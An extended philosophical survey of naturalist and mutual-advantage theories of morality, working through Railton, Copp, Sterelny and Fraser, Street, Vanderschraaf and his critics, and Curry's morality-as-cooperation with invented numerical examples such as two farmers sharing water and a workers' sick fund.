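| Rule | A's harvest | B's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4 | 1 |
| They take the water on alternate days | 5 | 5 |
| A takes it on most days | 7 | 2 |
| B takes it on most days | 2 | 7 |

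Both farmers would benefit from alternate days or from the rule that favours A. The rule that favours B would leave A worse off than having no rule.

Whether a rule is stable depends on what A gains by breaking it. Suppose he can take all the water for one season and harvest 8, but B then permanently stops maintaining the channel. If there is always a chance *p* of another season, A does at least as well by keeping a rule if it gives him at least 8 − 4*p*. When *p* is 0.9 he needs 4.4, so he will keep either of the rules that benefit both. When *p* is 0.7 he needs 5.2, so he will keep only the one that favours him. B will keep either, because A can cut off his water the day he stops work. If A could take some of B's water at night without B noticing, he would have a selfish reason to do so under either rule.

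Anyone who knew the farmers' values, power and information could work all this out, and someone who thinks morality is an illusion could accept every result. But the results don't include the claim that A ought to share the water equally. Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how.

### Goals that turn facts into "oughts"

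Some steps from "is" to "ought" are harmless. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives the example of a roof that collapsed under snow because its rafters were two inches by six, when they ought to have been two by eight. That "ought" follows from facts about snow and timber because everyone assumes that builders want roofs to stay up. If the farmers had an agreed goal, what they ought to do would follow from the facts about water. Naturalists, who think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, disagree about what the goal of morality is.

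For Railton, the goal is to satisfy the interests of everyone affected. A person's interests can differ from what he wants. Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach, craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his condition, he would want to drink clear liquids, so that is in his interest. Railton calls a rule right if a fully informed person who gave equal weight to everyone's interests would rationally approve of it. The alternate-days rule gives the farmers a combined harvest of 10, compared with 9 under either unequal rule. If a unit of harvest matters equally to both of them, alternate days is the right rule, even when A is unwilling to follow it.

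Railton also argues that rightness, defined this way, helps explain history. A society that ignores a group's interests risks discontent even if everyone in it believes it is just, and the discontent creates pressure to change its rules. He therefore expects societies to settle on rules against theft and assault sooner than on rules against slavery or caste, because almost anyone can steal but slaves can rarely threaten their masters. Railton thinks history roughly fits this pattern, but he calls his account sketchy and one-sided, and he admits that plantation slavery in the Americas began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

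A sceptic could say that people revolt because they resent being ignored, without mentioning rightness. Railton can reply that something still exists even if it can be explained in simpler terms. Chemists still talk about valence, which governs how atoms combine, although atomic physics explains it. However, other natural facts might explain the same history. In *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, Millum (2008) argues that a biological account of what morality is for identifies something that could play the explanatory role naturalists give to moral facts. So even a good explanation of past revolts would not show that Railton has chosen the right goal.

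In *Morality, Normativity, and Society*, Copp (1995) thinks every society needs a moral code so that its members can live together successfully. On his view, a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it over any other, and theft is wrong if the justified code prohibits it. People may currently follow a different code, so a whole society can be mistaken about right and wrong. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp accepts something similar to the view David Braybrooke finds in Aquinas, Hobbes, Locke, Hume and Rousseau, that moral judgements rest on what enables people to live together in thriving communities.

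Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, take the goal to be large and stable gains from cooperation. They hold that moral truths are maxims belonging to sets of norms that come close to achieving this. They think people evolved partly to notice which norms work, and still learn this by watching how neighbours with different norms fare. But moral beliefs also help people show loyalty and fit in, so many of them are false. Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thinking to ancient astronomy. Sailors with badly mistaken theories of the heavens could still navigate by the stars, because they could recognise particular stars and knew how they moved. Belief in witches gave no such help, because burning people did not protect crops.

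David Wong, in *Natural Moralities* (2006), also thinks that one function of morality is to promote cooperation. Another is to help individuals order their own conflicting motives. He argues that these functions, together with human nature, rule out many moralities but leave several that are adequate. A morality centred on individual rights may serve these functions as well as one centred on family and community. Wong adds that an adequate morality must be justifiable to the people it governs without relying on falsehoods. This excludes a caste system that depends on the belief that some people are naturally inferior.

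### What the knave can admit

A critic can accept all of Railton's facts and still ask whether the rule that best serves everyone's interests is right. Railton answers that no definition can close such a question, because nobody can prove a definition. He thinks we should judge a definition by whether it captures something people recognise as rightness and whether it helps build a good theory. A definition also need not be obvious. As Sterelny and Fraser point out, people knew a great deal about water before chemists discovered that it was H₂O.

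This is a reasonable reply to a doubt about words, but it does not give anyone a reason to act. Railton imagines Hume's sensible knave agreeing that his own attitude is unjust and adding, "But what is that to me?" The knave understands justice. He relies on the difference between honest people and those who only seem honest when he decides whom to cheat.

Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to be just, but denies that this releases him from the obligation. He compares moral standards with logical ones. A man who has confused two people he met years ago may hold contradictory beliefs about them. His beliefs are illogical, but if the confusion never affects what he does, he has no reason to spend a week sorting it out. Similarly, the knave's conduct can be wrong even if he would gain nothing by changing it. If duties depended on a person's desires, anyone could escape them by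 having bad enough desires. Railton criticises Harman for finding it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have killed six million Jews, even though Harman can call him evil.

Copp tries to make guidance part of what moral claims mean. According to a review of *Morality in a Natural World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a claim that something is wrong includes a standard forbidding it, so the claim does more than describe. But the knave can understand a standard and ignore it. Sterelny and Fraser say that moral facts motivate people only because of deep and fairly inflexible features of human personality, which some people may lack.

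Railton's reply is the best here, but it keeps the truth claim by giving up the authority claim. It may be true that A ought to share the water equally even if A has no reason to. Railton suggests changing social arrangements so that doing right is more often in people's interest, which for the farmers might mean giving B a key to the sluice.

### More than one good set of rules

Copp's definition refers to the code that a society would be rational to choose over any other, but there may be no such code. A village might do equally well whether the eldest child inherits the farm or all the children share it. Sterelny and Fraser expect such cases, since they think that the best norms vary with a group's size and way of life and that even one group may have several good options. "The eldest ought to inherit" and "the children ought to share" would then each belong to a good set of norms, but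 they cannot both be true without qualification.

The best reply is to divide moral claims into two kinds. A claim is true everywhere if every adequate set of rules supports it, and otherwise it is true only relative to a particular society's rules. "Do not torture people for fun" probably belongs to the first kind and rules about inheritance to the second. This is close to Wong's view. Copp's theory is relativist, but he too says, in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, that some acts are simply wrong. The facts about cooperation can also rule out some stable customs. Sterelny and Fraser describe a community where men must not talk to women. Each man has a reason to conform, because the others would find him strange if he didn't, but the custom prevents useful cooperation, so the belief behind it is false.

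This division works well for inheritance but less well for the two farmers. B complains that, of the several rules that would benefit them both, A has imposed the one that leaves B with 2 instead of 5. Sterelny and Fraser require the gains to be "appropriately distributed", and they expect rules to be stable when they are fair enough to give almost everyone a reason to keep cooperating. But B has a reason to keep cooperating even when he gets 2, since he would otherwise get 1. When *p* is 0.7, the fairer rule is the unstable one. B has nothing to complain about if "fair enough" means only that people will keep the rule. If it means more, the extra requirement must be based on something other than stability.

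### Whose interests count

Copp's theory also depends on where one society ends and another begins. In the earlier example, two clans made peace and enslaved a third people. If only the clans belong to the society, slavery may help it meet its needs. If all three peoples belong, a code that sacrifices one of them is much harder to justify. Copp can reasonably say that owners and slaves live and work together, so they already form one society. But this would not protect a people whom the clans exterminated instead of enslaving, since the clans would never have lived with them.

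Railton avoids drawing such a boundary because he counts everyone affected, whether or not they can resist. But he adds up people's interests and aims for the highest total, so his theory has the same difficulty as Harsanyi's appeal to the highest average. On the earlier figures, slavery produces the higher total unless the slaves suffer enough to outweigh what the clans gain.

Railton's account of how people discover moral facts has more trouble with the powerless. Discontent can change a society's rules only if the people the society neglects, or their allies, can apply pressure. Railton says in a footnote that children and future generations are a special problem because they cannot apply pressure. He attributes the protection societies sometimes give them to people who include others' interests in their own, much as a person looks after his future self. This explanation is plausible,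 but it relies on concern for others, not on anything the children can offer.

Counting everyone equally also needs a defence. Railton defends it by arguing that moral judgement, as people ordinarily understand it, does not always let the strongest party's interests prevail. That may be true, but it is a fact about what people mean by "moral", and unequal people would not agree to count everyone equally if they were bargaining. So even if Railton has found what makes moral claims true, it includes more than facts about cooperation.

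Railton calls the resulting point of view impartial but human, so it is unclear whether the stray dog's interests count. The dog clearly has an interest in avoiding pain, but his method for identifying interests is hard to apply to it, because the method requires imagining the individual with complete knowledge of its own circumstances. We can easily imagine Lonnie knowing all about dehydration, but a dog with that kind of knowledge would have a mind very unlike a real dog's.

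### Prison gangs

People can also cooperate well to harm others. The members of a prison gang might share what they have, defend one another and punish informers. They might use this solidarity to extort money from other prisoners, who together lose twice as much as the gang gains. The gang's rules could still be stable and benefit every member, and a member who refused to help with the extortion would be letting his partners down. If moral truths are just norms that help a group cooperate, it seems true, relative to the gang, that he ought to help.

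A defender can answer by considering everyone in the prison. The gang gains 60 in total, but its victims lose 120. On Railton's theory, both amounts count, so the extortion is wrong. Copp can say that a gang is not a society, because it depends on outsiders for food, recruits and money. Sterelny and Fraser can say that the prisoners would gain more from rules under which nobody extorted anything.

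These replies are strong when a better arrangement is available. But suppose the guards have lost control, and without the gang each of the forty prisoners would lose 5 to constant fighting. They lose only 3 by paying the gang, so its rule now benefits everyone, as did the tribute that armed riders collected from the farmers. Sterelny and Fraser could still say that an honest prison administration would be better. But if no such administration is possible, their theory seems to imply that the gang's rules are at least partly true. Some people will accept this, since even the victims might then prefer that the gang stay in charge.

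Looking at a larger group doesn't help if the victims have nothing to contribute. Suppose a prosperous country takes the land of a small, defenceless people whose labour it does not need and whom nobody else will help. Leaving them alone would increase only their own gains from cooperation, and the country would not get the land. To condemn the seizure, a theory has to count the victims' interests for their own sake. Railton's theory can do this because it begins with interests, but a theory that begins with the gains from cooperation cannot.

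### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution challenges the view that moral truths hold independently of all human values. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, almost everyone thinks they owe more to their own children than to strangers and should help people who have helped them. Such attitudes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they should kill other men's infants, and women might not resent them for it.

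Someone who believes in independent moral truths must say whether natural selection had anything to do with those truths. If it did not, most moral beliefs are probably mistaken. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which could arrive only by luck. Careful reflection would not correct these mistakes, because people test some of their values against others, and evolution has influenced them all.

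The alternative is that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks another explanation is simpler, clearer and better at showing why people make these particular judgements. People who felt they should return favours did return them, and so received more help. The feeling helped them whether or not it was true, much as a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect without believing anything.

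Street admits that her evolutionary story is partly speculative, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on it. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it fail.

Sterelny and Fraser answer more directly that if moral facts are facts about cooperation, they are already part of Street's simpler explanation, because returning favours worked only where people could gain by cooperating. So selection could have favoured people who noticed such facts, and nobody needs to add a separate realm of moral truth.

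But this answer assumes that the facts people evolved to notice are the moral ones. People also evolved to notice who was weak enough to rob, and we don't call that moral knowledge. Anyone who counts only the facts about cooperation as moral is relying on the belief that cooperation is better than robbery, and Street can ask where that belief came from.

If the lion-like people in the example cooperated best under rules that allowed killing infants, Sterelny and Fraser's theory would imply that the killing was permissible for them. Sterelny and Fraser accept a similar result about cruelty. They expect a rule against cruelty to belong to most good sets of norms, but say our moral response to cruelty would probably be different if cooperation required wide support for cruel punishments.

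### Whether concern for others rests on firmer facts

Someone who thinks cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the victim can point to a simpler fact, which is that the stray dog is in pain, whatever its bargaining position. But the claim that its pain gives the man a reason to stop also moves from "is" to "ought". He can reply, as the knave did, that the dog's pain doesn't matter to him.

Terminal concern also has an evolutionary history. Selection gave people stronger feelings for their children than for strangers, and it could have given them different ones. So Street's argument applies to the supposedly independent truth that suffering is bad as much as to the supposedly independent truth that promises bind. Street contrasts realism with views on which people's reasons depend on their own values. On one such view, people have a reason if they would still judge that they had it after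 making their values fit together as well as possible. Someone who cares about the dog for its own sake could then have a real reason to protect it, while someone who would never care about it might have none.

Reasons based on cooperation are just as contingent, though they apply to many selfish people as well as kind ones. Farmer A may dislike B and still need him to maintain the channel. But if A buys a pump and no longer needs the channel, he loses that reason to share the water. Someone who cared about B for B's own sake would still have a reason to share, because B's crops would need water as much as before. But if A has never cared about B, B's need does not show that A is irrational for refusing to share.

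## Vanderschraaf's game with vulnerable members, and the replies, 2011 to 2024

Once farmer A has a pump, B has nothing to offer him, and the vulnerability objection is about people in B's position. Peter Vanderschraaf thinks this objection depends on an assumption that defenders of mutual advantage can drop. In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), he describes a society that follows rules for mutual advantage and still protects members who can never give anything back. He developed the argument in his 2019 book *Strategic Justice*, and other philosophers have since disagreed about how much such an example proves.

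### Justice as a kind of convention

Like Lewis, Vanderschraaf treats a convention as one of several possible equilibria, but *Strategic Justice* uses correlated equilibria, in which people can base their choices on a shared signal. For example, A and B might toss a coin to choose between two restaurants, Luigi's and Fabio's. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by going alone to the other restaurant. For Vanderschraaf, conventions of justice are those that solve problems in which people's interests partly agree and partly conflict.

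Calling a rule conventional usually suggests that nobody minds which rule people follow, as with driving on the left. But Eriksson points out that farmers care a great deal whether they help one another with the harvest or each work alone. Vanderschraaf answers that a convention is arbitrary only in the sense that people had other options, and they may strongly prefer some options to others.

He sets four conditions for a system of justice as mutual advantage:

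1. People's interests conflict.
2. Those who contribute do better than they would if nobody followed the rules.
3. Each person expects others to stop restraining themselves towards her if she breaks the rules.
4. Each person expects others to restrain themselves towards her if she keeps them.

The second condition is fairly easy to meet. According to Sugden, Vanderschraaf compares the rules with a free-for-all in which people try to gain at one another's expense without even ordinary caution. People who can contribute would be better off under almost any order than in that free-for-all.

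### Dropping the contribution requirement

The third condition denies benefits to people who don't follow the rules, which seems to exclude the powerless. Vanderschraaf replies that it applies only to people who could have followed them, so it does not settle whether a newborn baby gets a share. To exclude the baby, a theorist has to add what Vanderschraaf calls the Contribution Requirement, which gives a share only to those who contribute. He thinks the vulnerability objection assumes this requirement, and that a theory of mutual advantage can do without it while still requiring contributions from people who can make them.

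He is right that his four conditions don't include the requirement. But without it, the theory has no obvious limit on whom it includes. Even a stray dog might qualify, since it has never refused to contribute. Vanderschraaf concluded in his 2011 paper that the real danger was a theory that included too much, because a society might then have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals.

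Vanderschraaf expects communities to limit membership to humans because that boundary stands out. He may well be right, but skin colour stands out too. In the bargaining model of Axtell and colleagues, a meaningless difference in colour was enough to sustain a class system. An obvious boundary can therefore determine who belongs without giving those it excludes any reason to accept it.

### Providers and recipients

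Vanderschraaf describes a repeated game to show that self-interested people could share with someone who never contributes. In each period, members meet in new pairs. One member, the provider, produces a good and decides how much to offer the other. An active recipient can accept the offer or refuse it, and refusing destroys the whole good. An inactive recipient can do neither and gets whatever the provider chooses to give. Roles are assigned at random, and the game has no fixed last period.

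Everyone follows this rule:

- A provider offers half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and refuses every offer from a guilty one, however generous.
- A person is guilty if she has ever offered an innocent partner less than half.

Suppose a provider meets an unconscious recipient and keeps the whole good. From then on, nobody will offer the provider anything when he is a recipient, and active recipients will destroy what he produces. Other people's reactions therefore protect the unconscious recipient, even though she can't retaliate herself.

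A recipient who refuses a generous offer from a guilty provider loses half the good. No one suffers this loss while everyone obeys, because then nobody is guilty. But if someone short-changes an inactive recipient, the people he meets later must be willing to lose something to punish him, even though the inactive recipient may never be able to thank them.

Members who are sometimes inactive do better when providers share with everyone than when providers share only with active recipients or keep everything, because sharing with everyone insures them against being inactive. In a group whose members all have the same chances, they gain from this insurance only if half the good is worth more than half as much as the whole. Half a loaf, for example, is worth a great deal to someone with no food, and the second half is worth less. If every slice were equally valuable, sharing would redistribute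 the same total and nobody would gain on average.

### What the threshold of 0.2929 measures

Some people are inactive more often than others, and some meet inactive partners more often. Vanderschraaf considers a member who meets an inactive recipient every time he is the provider. This member gives away half of what he produces to people who could not have stopped him from keeping it. Eriksson reports that the member still does better under a rule of sharing with everyone than under one of sharing only with active recipients, as long as he is himself inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time.

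A simple calculation gives the same figure. Suppose he is always the provider when he is active, and he values a portion of the good at the square root of its size, so half is worth about 0.71 of the whole. If providers share with everyone, he gets half in every period, worth 0.71. If they share only with active recipients, he gets the whole good, worth 1, when he is active and nothing when he is inactive. If he is inactive for a fraction *t* of the time, he averages 1 − *t*, which is less than 0.71 once *t* is above 0.2929. If half the good were worth half the whole, the threshold would be 0.5.

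The threshold therefore measures how often a contributor must need help himself before he benefits from helping everyone. In this calculation, a healthy man who is inactive for only 10 per cent of his life averages 0.90 under the narrower rule and 0.71 under the wider one, so he would choose the narrower rule. The threshold does not measure how helpless a recipient can be before the others do better without her, which Eriksson considers the more important question. She asks what happens when some members are inactive almost all the time and the others can identify them.

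### Ten workers and a sick fund

Sugden's mutual aid game, which Vanderschraaf adapted, makes this easier to calculate. It models a practice in some working-class communities in Britain before the welfare state, where coworkers collected money for anyone who was sick or injured. In each period one worker, chosen at random, is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. After each period the game has a fixed chance of ending.

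Everyone starts in good standing, and the healthy workers contribute whenever the sick worker is in good standing. Someone who fails to make a required contribution loses good standing but regains it by making a later one. This is more forgiving than Vanderschraaf's rule, under which one offence makes a person permanently guilty. To represent Vanderschraaf's argument, Sugden adds a few members who fall sick as often as anyone else but can never contribute. Under the revised rule, they are always in good standing.

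In an invented example, ten people belong to a fund, and two of them can never pay. Every healthy member who can pay gives 1, which is worth 2 to the sick member.

If the fund covers everyone, an able member receives 14 when he is sick, because the seven other able members each pay. He is sick in one period out of ten, so he receives an average of 1.4 per period. He pays 1 in each of the other nine, an average of 0.9, so his net gain is 0.5. If the fund excludes the two members who can't pay, he still receives 1.4 on average but pays only when one of the other seven able members is sick. His average payment falls to 0.7 and his net gain rises to 0.7. With no fund, he gets 0. The two who can't pay receive an average of 1.6 each if the fund covers them and nothing if it doesn't.

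The same calculation for different numbers of people who can never pay gives these net gains for each able member:

| Members who can never pay | Fund covers everyone | Fund excludes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The able members do better with a fund that covers everyone than with no fund, as long as no more than four of the ten members are permanently unable to pay. But, as with insurance against disability, they always do even better by leaving out those who can never pay.

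With two such members, both the fund that includes them and the fund that excludes them can last if the workers expect to stay together long enough, even though no able member is altruistic. Suppose an able member of the inclusive fund skips a payment when one of the two is sick. He saves 1, but he may fall sick before he regains his standing, and then he loses 14. Paying is at least as good for him as skipping if the chance of another period is two thirds or more. Under the fund that excludes the two, the threshold is about 59 per cent.

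Whether the wider fund is mutually advantageous depends on who counts as a party to it. If all ten people are parties, only the wider fund makes every party better off than having no fund. If only the eight who can pay are parties, both funds benefit every party, and the narrower one benefits them more. The condition of mutual advantage does not determine which group to use. Vanderschraaf can reasonably start with all ten, since they live in the same society, but he then includes the two who cannot pay before asking what anyone would gain by including them.

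### Would the able members exclude the others?

Eriksson accepts that self-interested people could agree to share with someone who never contributes, but she denies that they would. The eight able members would have a net gain of 0.5 if they shared with the two vulnerable members and 0.7 if they didn't, so if they care only about themselves, they won't share. Punishment could sustain a fund that includes the two once it exists, but the eight could just as easily punish anyone who gives the two money. Eriksson says Vanderschraaf hasn't explained why egoists would choose to punish people for failing to help the permanently vulnerable.

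One answer is that the eight may never get to choose between the funds. If the fund already covers everyone, nobody gains by being the only one who stops paying for the two, so the eight would have to change the rule together. This might be difficult in a large society with no central authority, and that difficulty could explain why some generous customs last after people notice what they give up. But eight workmates could easily agree to change the rule, and a parliament can cut a disability benefit with one vote.

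Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual advantage"), considers two other reasons egoists might include people who can't contribute. The egoists may be unable to identify these people, or it may cost too much to keep checking. In the example, the eight together save 1.6 per period by excluding the two, so they would cover everyone if checking cost more than that. Eriksson replies that severe disabilities and illnesses are often obvious, and that many public benefits go specifically to people who have them. A government that wanted to save money could abolish those benefits without checking anyone.

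She also considers a rule that would require the existing members to admit anyone who does not refuse to contribute. The able members would then compare staying with leaving. People who grow tomatoes together can start another plot somewhere else, but citizens can't set up another state so easily, so in a state the two have some protection against the eight leaving. However, the eight could stay and change the shares so that people get back only in proportion to what they put in. The two would then remain members but receive almost nothing.

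A different reply questions Eriksson's reading of Vanderschraaf's agents as purely self-interested. A note in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* quotes Vanderschraaf as saying that his account does "not presuppose that the members of society have only egoistic preferences". Suppose an able member cares about each of the other nine, able or not, at least one ninth as much as he cares about himself. Covering the two vulnerable members costs him 0.2 per period and costs the other seven able members 1.4 in total, but the two gain 3.2 in total. He will therefore favour the wider fund or be indifferent.

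Even this small amount of concern solves the problem Eriksson raises, but it adds something other than mutual advantage, just as counting the man's pity among his payoffs did in the stray dog case.

Eriksson's objection does not refute all of Vanderschraaf's result. Earlier theories often assumed that the parties were very similar. His game shows that people can have selfish reasons to share equally even when some contribute much more than others and are inactive much less often. This covers most illnesses and injuries, most childhoods and some disabilities. It is a considerable achievement, but it does not cover the people the vulnerability objection is mainly about.

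### Whether dropping the requirement adds a moral premise

Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for starting the bargain from a position in which people already respect one another's property. He thinks property rights should result from the agreement, and that by assuming them beforehand, Gauthier has borrowed from Locke's theory of natural rights. Eriksson makes a similar complaint about Vanderschraaf, who drops the Contribution Requirement because a theory that left out the powerless would not match people's considered judgements about justice. Self-interested contributors have no such reason to drop it, so Eriksson thinks he has also borrowed from another theory.

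Vanderschraaf could reply that leaving out a restriction does not add a premise. That is a good reply if he claims only that rules for mutual advantage may protect the powerless, because his four conditions permit both the fund that covers everyone and the one that excludes the two. But if he says that justice requires the wider fund, he needs a reason to prefer it, and the eight have a selfish reason to prefer the narrower one.

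Vanderschraaf adds a condition for choosing among equilibria, called Baseline Consistency, which allows only agreements that people would not have to renegotiate if the cooperative surplus grew or shrank. He presents it as a technical condition, but Eriksson doubts that it is morally neutral. Some theories hold that justice concerns only people below a certain level of welfare, and on such a theory a change in the surplus could change what people owe one another. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, argues that the condition is plausible only because of principles that come before any convention. He also worries that Vanderschraaf goes outside mutual advantage, as Vanderschraaf accuses others of doing.

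Even with Baseline Consistency, several equilibria remain, some less equal than others. Vanderschraaf evidently does not think that rational agreement alone makes all of them just, because he tests his theory against independent judgements about the powerless. Eriksson finds the theory more promising as an explanation of why people came to share as they do, and Vanderschraaf has described his project as mainly explanatory. Such an explanation would support the origin claim but not the content claim.

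### Justice or humanity

Sugden agrees that the wider fund can be a convention and that its members can be morally obliged to follow it, but he denies that the relationship between the two groups is mutually advantageous. Mutual aid could begin with pairs of people, such as two farmers who help with each other's harvest, and then spread to larger groups. But a self-interested farmer would never make such an agreement with someone who could not help him in return.

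He suggests two ways the fund might come to include people who can't pay. In the first, people extend a familiar rule a little further than its original purpose required. "Everyone who is not sick should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". In the second, the able members include them out of humanity. They have set up insurance that matters enormously to each of them, and it would be inhumane to refuse it to a workmate who, through no fault of his own, can't meet the entry conditions.

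These two explanations make different predictions, though Sugden does not test them. If the members cover the two only because they extended a rule without thinking, they may narrow the rule once someone works out that each of them could save 0.2 per period. If they extended it out of humanity, they will keep it after seeing the figures. In the second case, the members choose the rule out of concern for the two, and self-interest then helps to keep each member paying. Coordination helps to explain why they keep to the rule, but not why they chose it.

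As a follower of Hume, Sugden does not think it matters much whether the resulting duty is one of justice, since members of the fund will blame anyone who refuses to help the two. The two also benefit from the same penalties as everyone else, because a member who skips a payment loses her standing whether or not the sick person is able.

Eriksson thinks the label matters a good deal. People object much more strongly to an unjust society than to an ungenerous one, and a claim of justice appeals to citizens' equal status. Someone who must ask for kindness is in a weaker position, and charity has rarely been enough to give everyone a decent life. If someone proposed excluding the two from the sick fund, the two could call the proposal heartless on a claim of humanity alone, but they would need a claim of justice to say that the money was partly theirs.

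However, this argument shows why it would be good for the powerless to have claims of justice, not that they have them. Eriksson's example of five people who grow tomatoes together offers some evidence about people's intuitions. Most people would probably agree that the growers need not share the crop with outsiders. This seems clearest when the outsiders chose not to join, much less clear if they wanted to help but could not, and least clear if they have no other way to survive. Vanderschraaf's weaker requirement, that people contribute if they can, fits these reactions better than the Contribution Requirement does. But these reactions depend on need and fault, which a purely selfish grower would have no reason to consider.

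### Equal concern in every case

In *The silver bullet* (2022), the philosopher Jeppe von Platz accepts that Vanderschraaf's game shows how justice as mutual advantage can protect the powerless in some situations. But he argues that one favourable example can't answer the vulnerability objection, which he understands as saying that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations.

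The figures for the sick fund illustrate his point. With four members who can never pay, the other six still gain 0.1 each by covering everyone. If a fifth member loses the ability to pay, the remaining five each lose 0.1 by covering everyone, so they do better with no fund. The original four are as sick and needy as before, but they lose their protection because a fifth person can no longer pay. That seems a poor reason for justice to stop applying to them.

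A defender can deny that justice guarantees so much. When there is too little food for everyone to survive, perhaps no rule can protect everybody, and some philosophers hold that justice applies only in better conditions. But the group with five such members is not in that position. Each payment still helps the sick person twice as much as it hurts the person who makes it, and the able members could afford to pay, though they would be worse off if they did.

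A defender could also reject equal concern as a premise, because a contractarian is trying to work out what people owe one another without assuming that everyone counts equally. This reply is consistent, but von Platz's objection would be nearly as strong if justice required only that people give the powerless some help whenever they can easily do so. The theory can't guarantee even that much unless the able members gain from helping or someone cares about those who need help.

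### Impossible, uncertain or unlikely

Chad Van Schoelandt's paper *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* separates three claims that are easy to confuse. A critic might say that a mutual advantage theory can't possibly protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, or that it probably won't protect them.

A single possible case is enough to refute the first claim, that self-interested people could never maintain a rule that helps the permanently powerless. Van Schoelandt thinks Vanderschraaf supplies one, and the sick fund is another, so the claim is wrong. Mutual advantage can also easily explain rules that protect people who are powerless only for a time. Everyone sleeps, so everyone has reason to want a rule against robbing people in their sleep. An insurance company must pay a sick customer even though he can do nothing for it now.

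Van Schoelandt admits that the second claim is true. He says a defender must argue that nobody should demand such a guarantee from a theory of justice. That argument seems reasonable if the guarantee is that people will actually behave well, because no moral theory can ensure that. But a theory can imply that people act wrongly when they behave badly. If the eight exclude the two, a critic who believes in equal concern can say that the eight have acted unjustly. A defender who bases justice on whichever convention a group adopts can't say so, unless the theory includes something besides mutual advantage, such as the second level that Michael Moehler adds to the social contract.

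Eriksson's argument supports the third claim, since she thinks egoists would be likely to exclude people they knew to be permanently vulnerable. Van Schoelandt treats the claim as a subject for research, and proposes studying which conditions make inclusion more likely, which create vulnerability, and which make people better able to cooperate. This is difficult partly because much of what people contribute happens outside markets and is hard to measure. A woman who looks after her grandchildren may appear to take more than she contributes if nobody counts her work.

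Suppose equipment or training would enable one of the two people who can't pay into the sick fund to pay like everyone else. If the fund already covers her, each of the other eight gains 0.2 per period when she starts paying, or 1.6 altogether. If it excludes her, they gain only 0.8 altogether. So a group that already supports people who can't contribute gains twice as much by helping them become contributors, while a group that excludes them may leave them dependent because the help isn't worth paying for. A group that started with some concern for the two could end up with fewer people who need it, although no equipment or training would enable a person in a permanent coma to pay.

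## Surveys of moral rules and experiments on moral judgement, 2013 to 2026

Van Schoelandt leaves it to researchers to find out how often rules for mutual advantage protect people who can give nothing back. Since 2013, psychologists and anthropologists have studied the broader question of whether people's actual moral rules and judgements look like solutions to problems of cooperation.

### Competing to be chosen as a partner

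Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, consider people who can choose their partners, whereas most of the evolutionary models described so far assign them. They propose that the human sense of fairness evolved because individuals competed to be chosen for projects that benefited everyone involved. In their account, nobody wanted to work with a person who offered too little, and partners exploited anyone who offered too much, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits impartially.

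In an invented example, hunters work in pairs, and each pair catches twice what its members would catch alone. A good hunter who would catch 6 alone can join another good hunter and take home 12. If he joins a poor hunter who would catch 2 alone, the pair catches 16, and he will insist on 12 because he can get that elsewhere. The poor hunter gets the other 4, which is also what she would get with another poor hunter. Each hunter's share is therefore proportional to their contribution. Baumard and colleagues say people's choices in economic games fit this pattern, since people take account of effort, talent and what each person seems to have a right to.

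The result depends on both partners being able to leave. If a good hunter can't find anyone else to work with, he will accept anything above 6, so an equally good partner who has other options can keep almost 18 of their 24.

Baumard and colleagues distinguish why fairness evolved from how a fair person thinks, so their proposal is compatible with sincere fairness. It explains concern for the powerless less well. For example, under their proposal, a good hunter who takes along someone who catches nothing would want to keep the whole catch.

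Warneken argues in *From partner choice to equity*, a commentary on the proposal, that setting merit aside to help those in need is an essential feature of human fairness. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, thinks people also invest in behaviour that makes them desirable partners. A hunter who feeds an orphan, for example, might attract better partners than one who only divides the catch fairly. This gives the strong a selfish reason to help the weak, but only when potential partners will find out and be impressed. Astrid, who is alone in space with her cat, has no such reason to be kind to it.

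### Seven kinds of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has a theory that covers much more than fairness. He holds that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and he calls this "morality-as-cooperation". Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, use game theory and evolutionary biology to identify seven kinds of cooperation, each with its own moral value:

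| Kind of cooperation | Example | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Caring for a frail parent | Family duty |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Following local conventions | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging favours | Paying a debt | Reciprocity |
| Settling conflicts by showing strength | Standing firm in battle | Bravery |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Obeying a chief | Respect |
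| Dividing what people dispute | Splitting the difference | Fairness |
| Recognising prior possession | Not stealing | Property rights |

Curry and colleagues use "cooperation" broadly enough to include deferring to a stronger rival. When two animals want the same food, for example, the weaker may give way after they compare their strength, which spares both a fight. Fairness also depends partly on strength in this theory, because one solution to a bargaining problem is to divide the goods in proportion to each side's power. Equally powerful parties then get equal shares.

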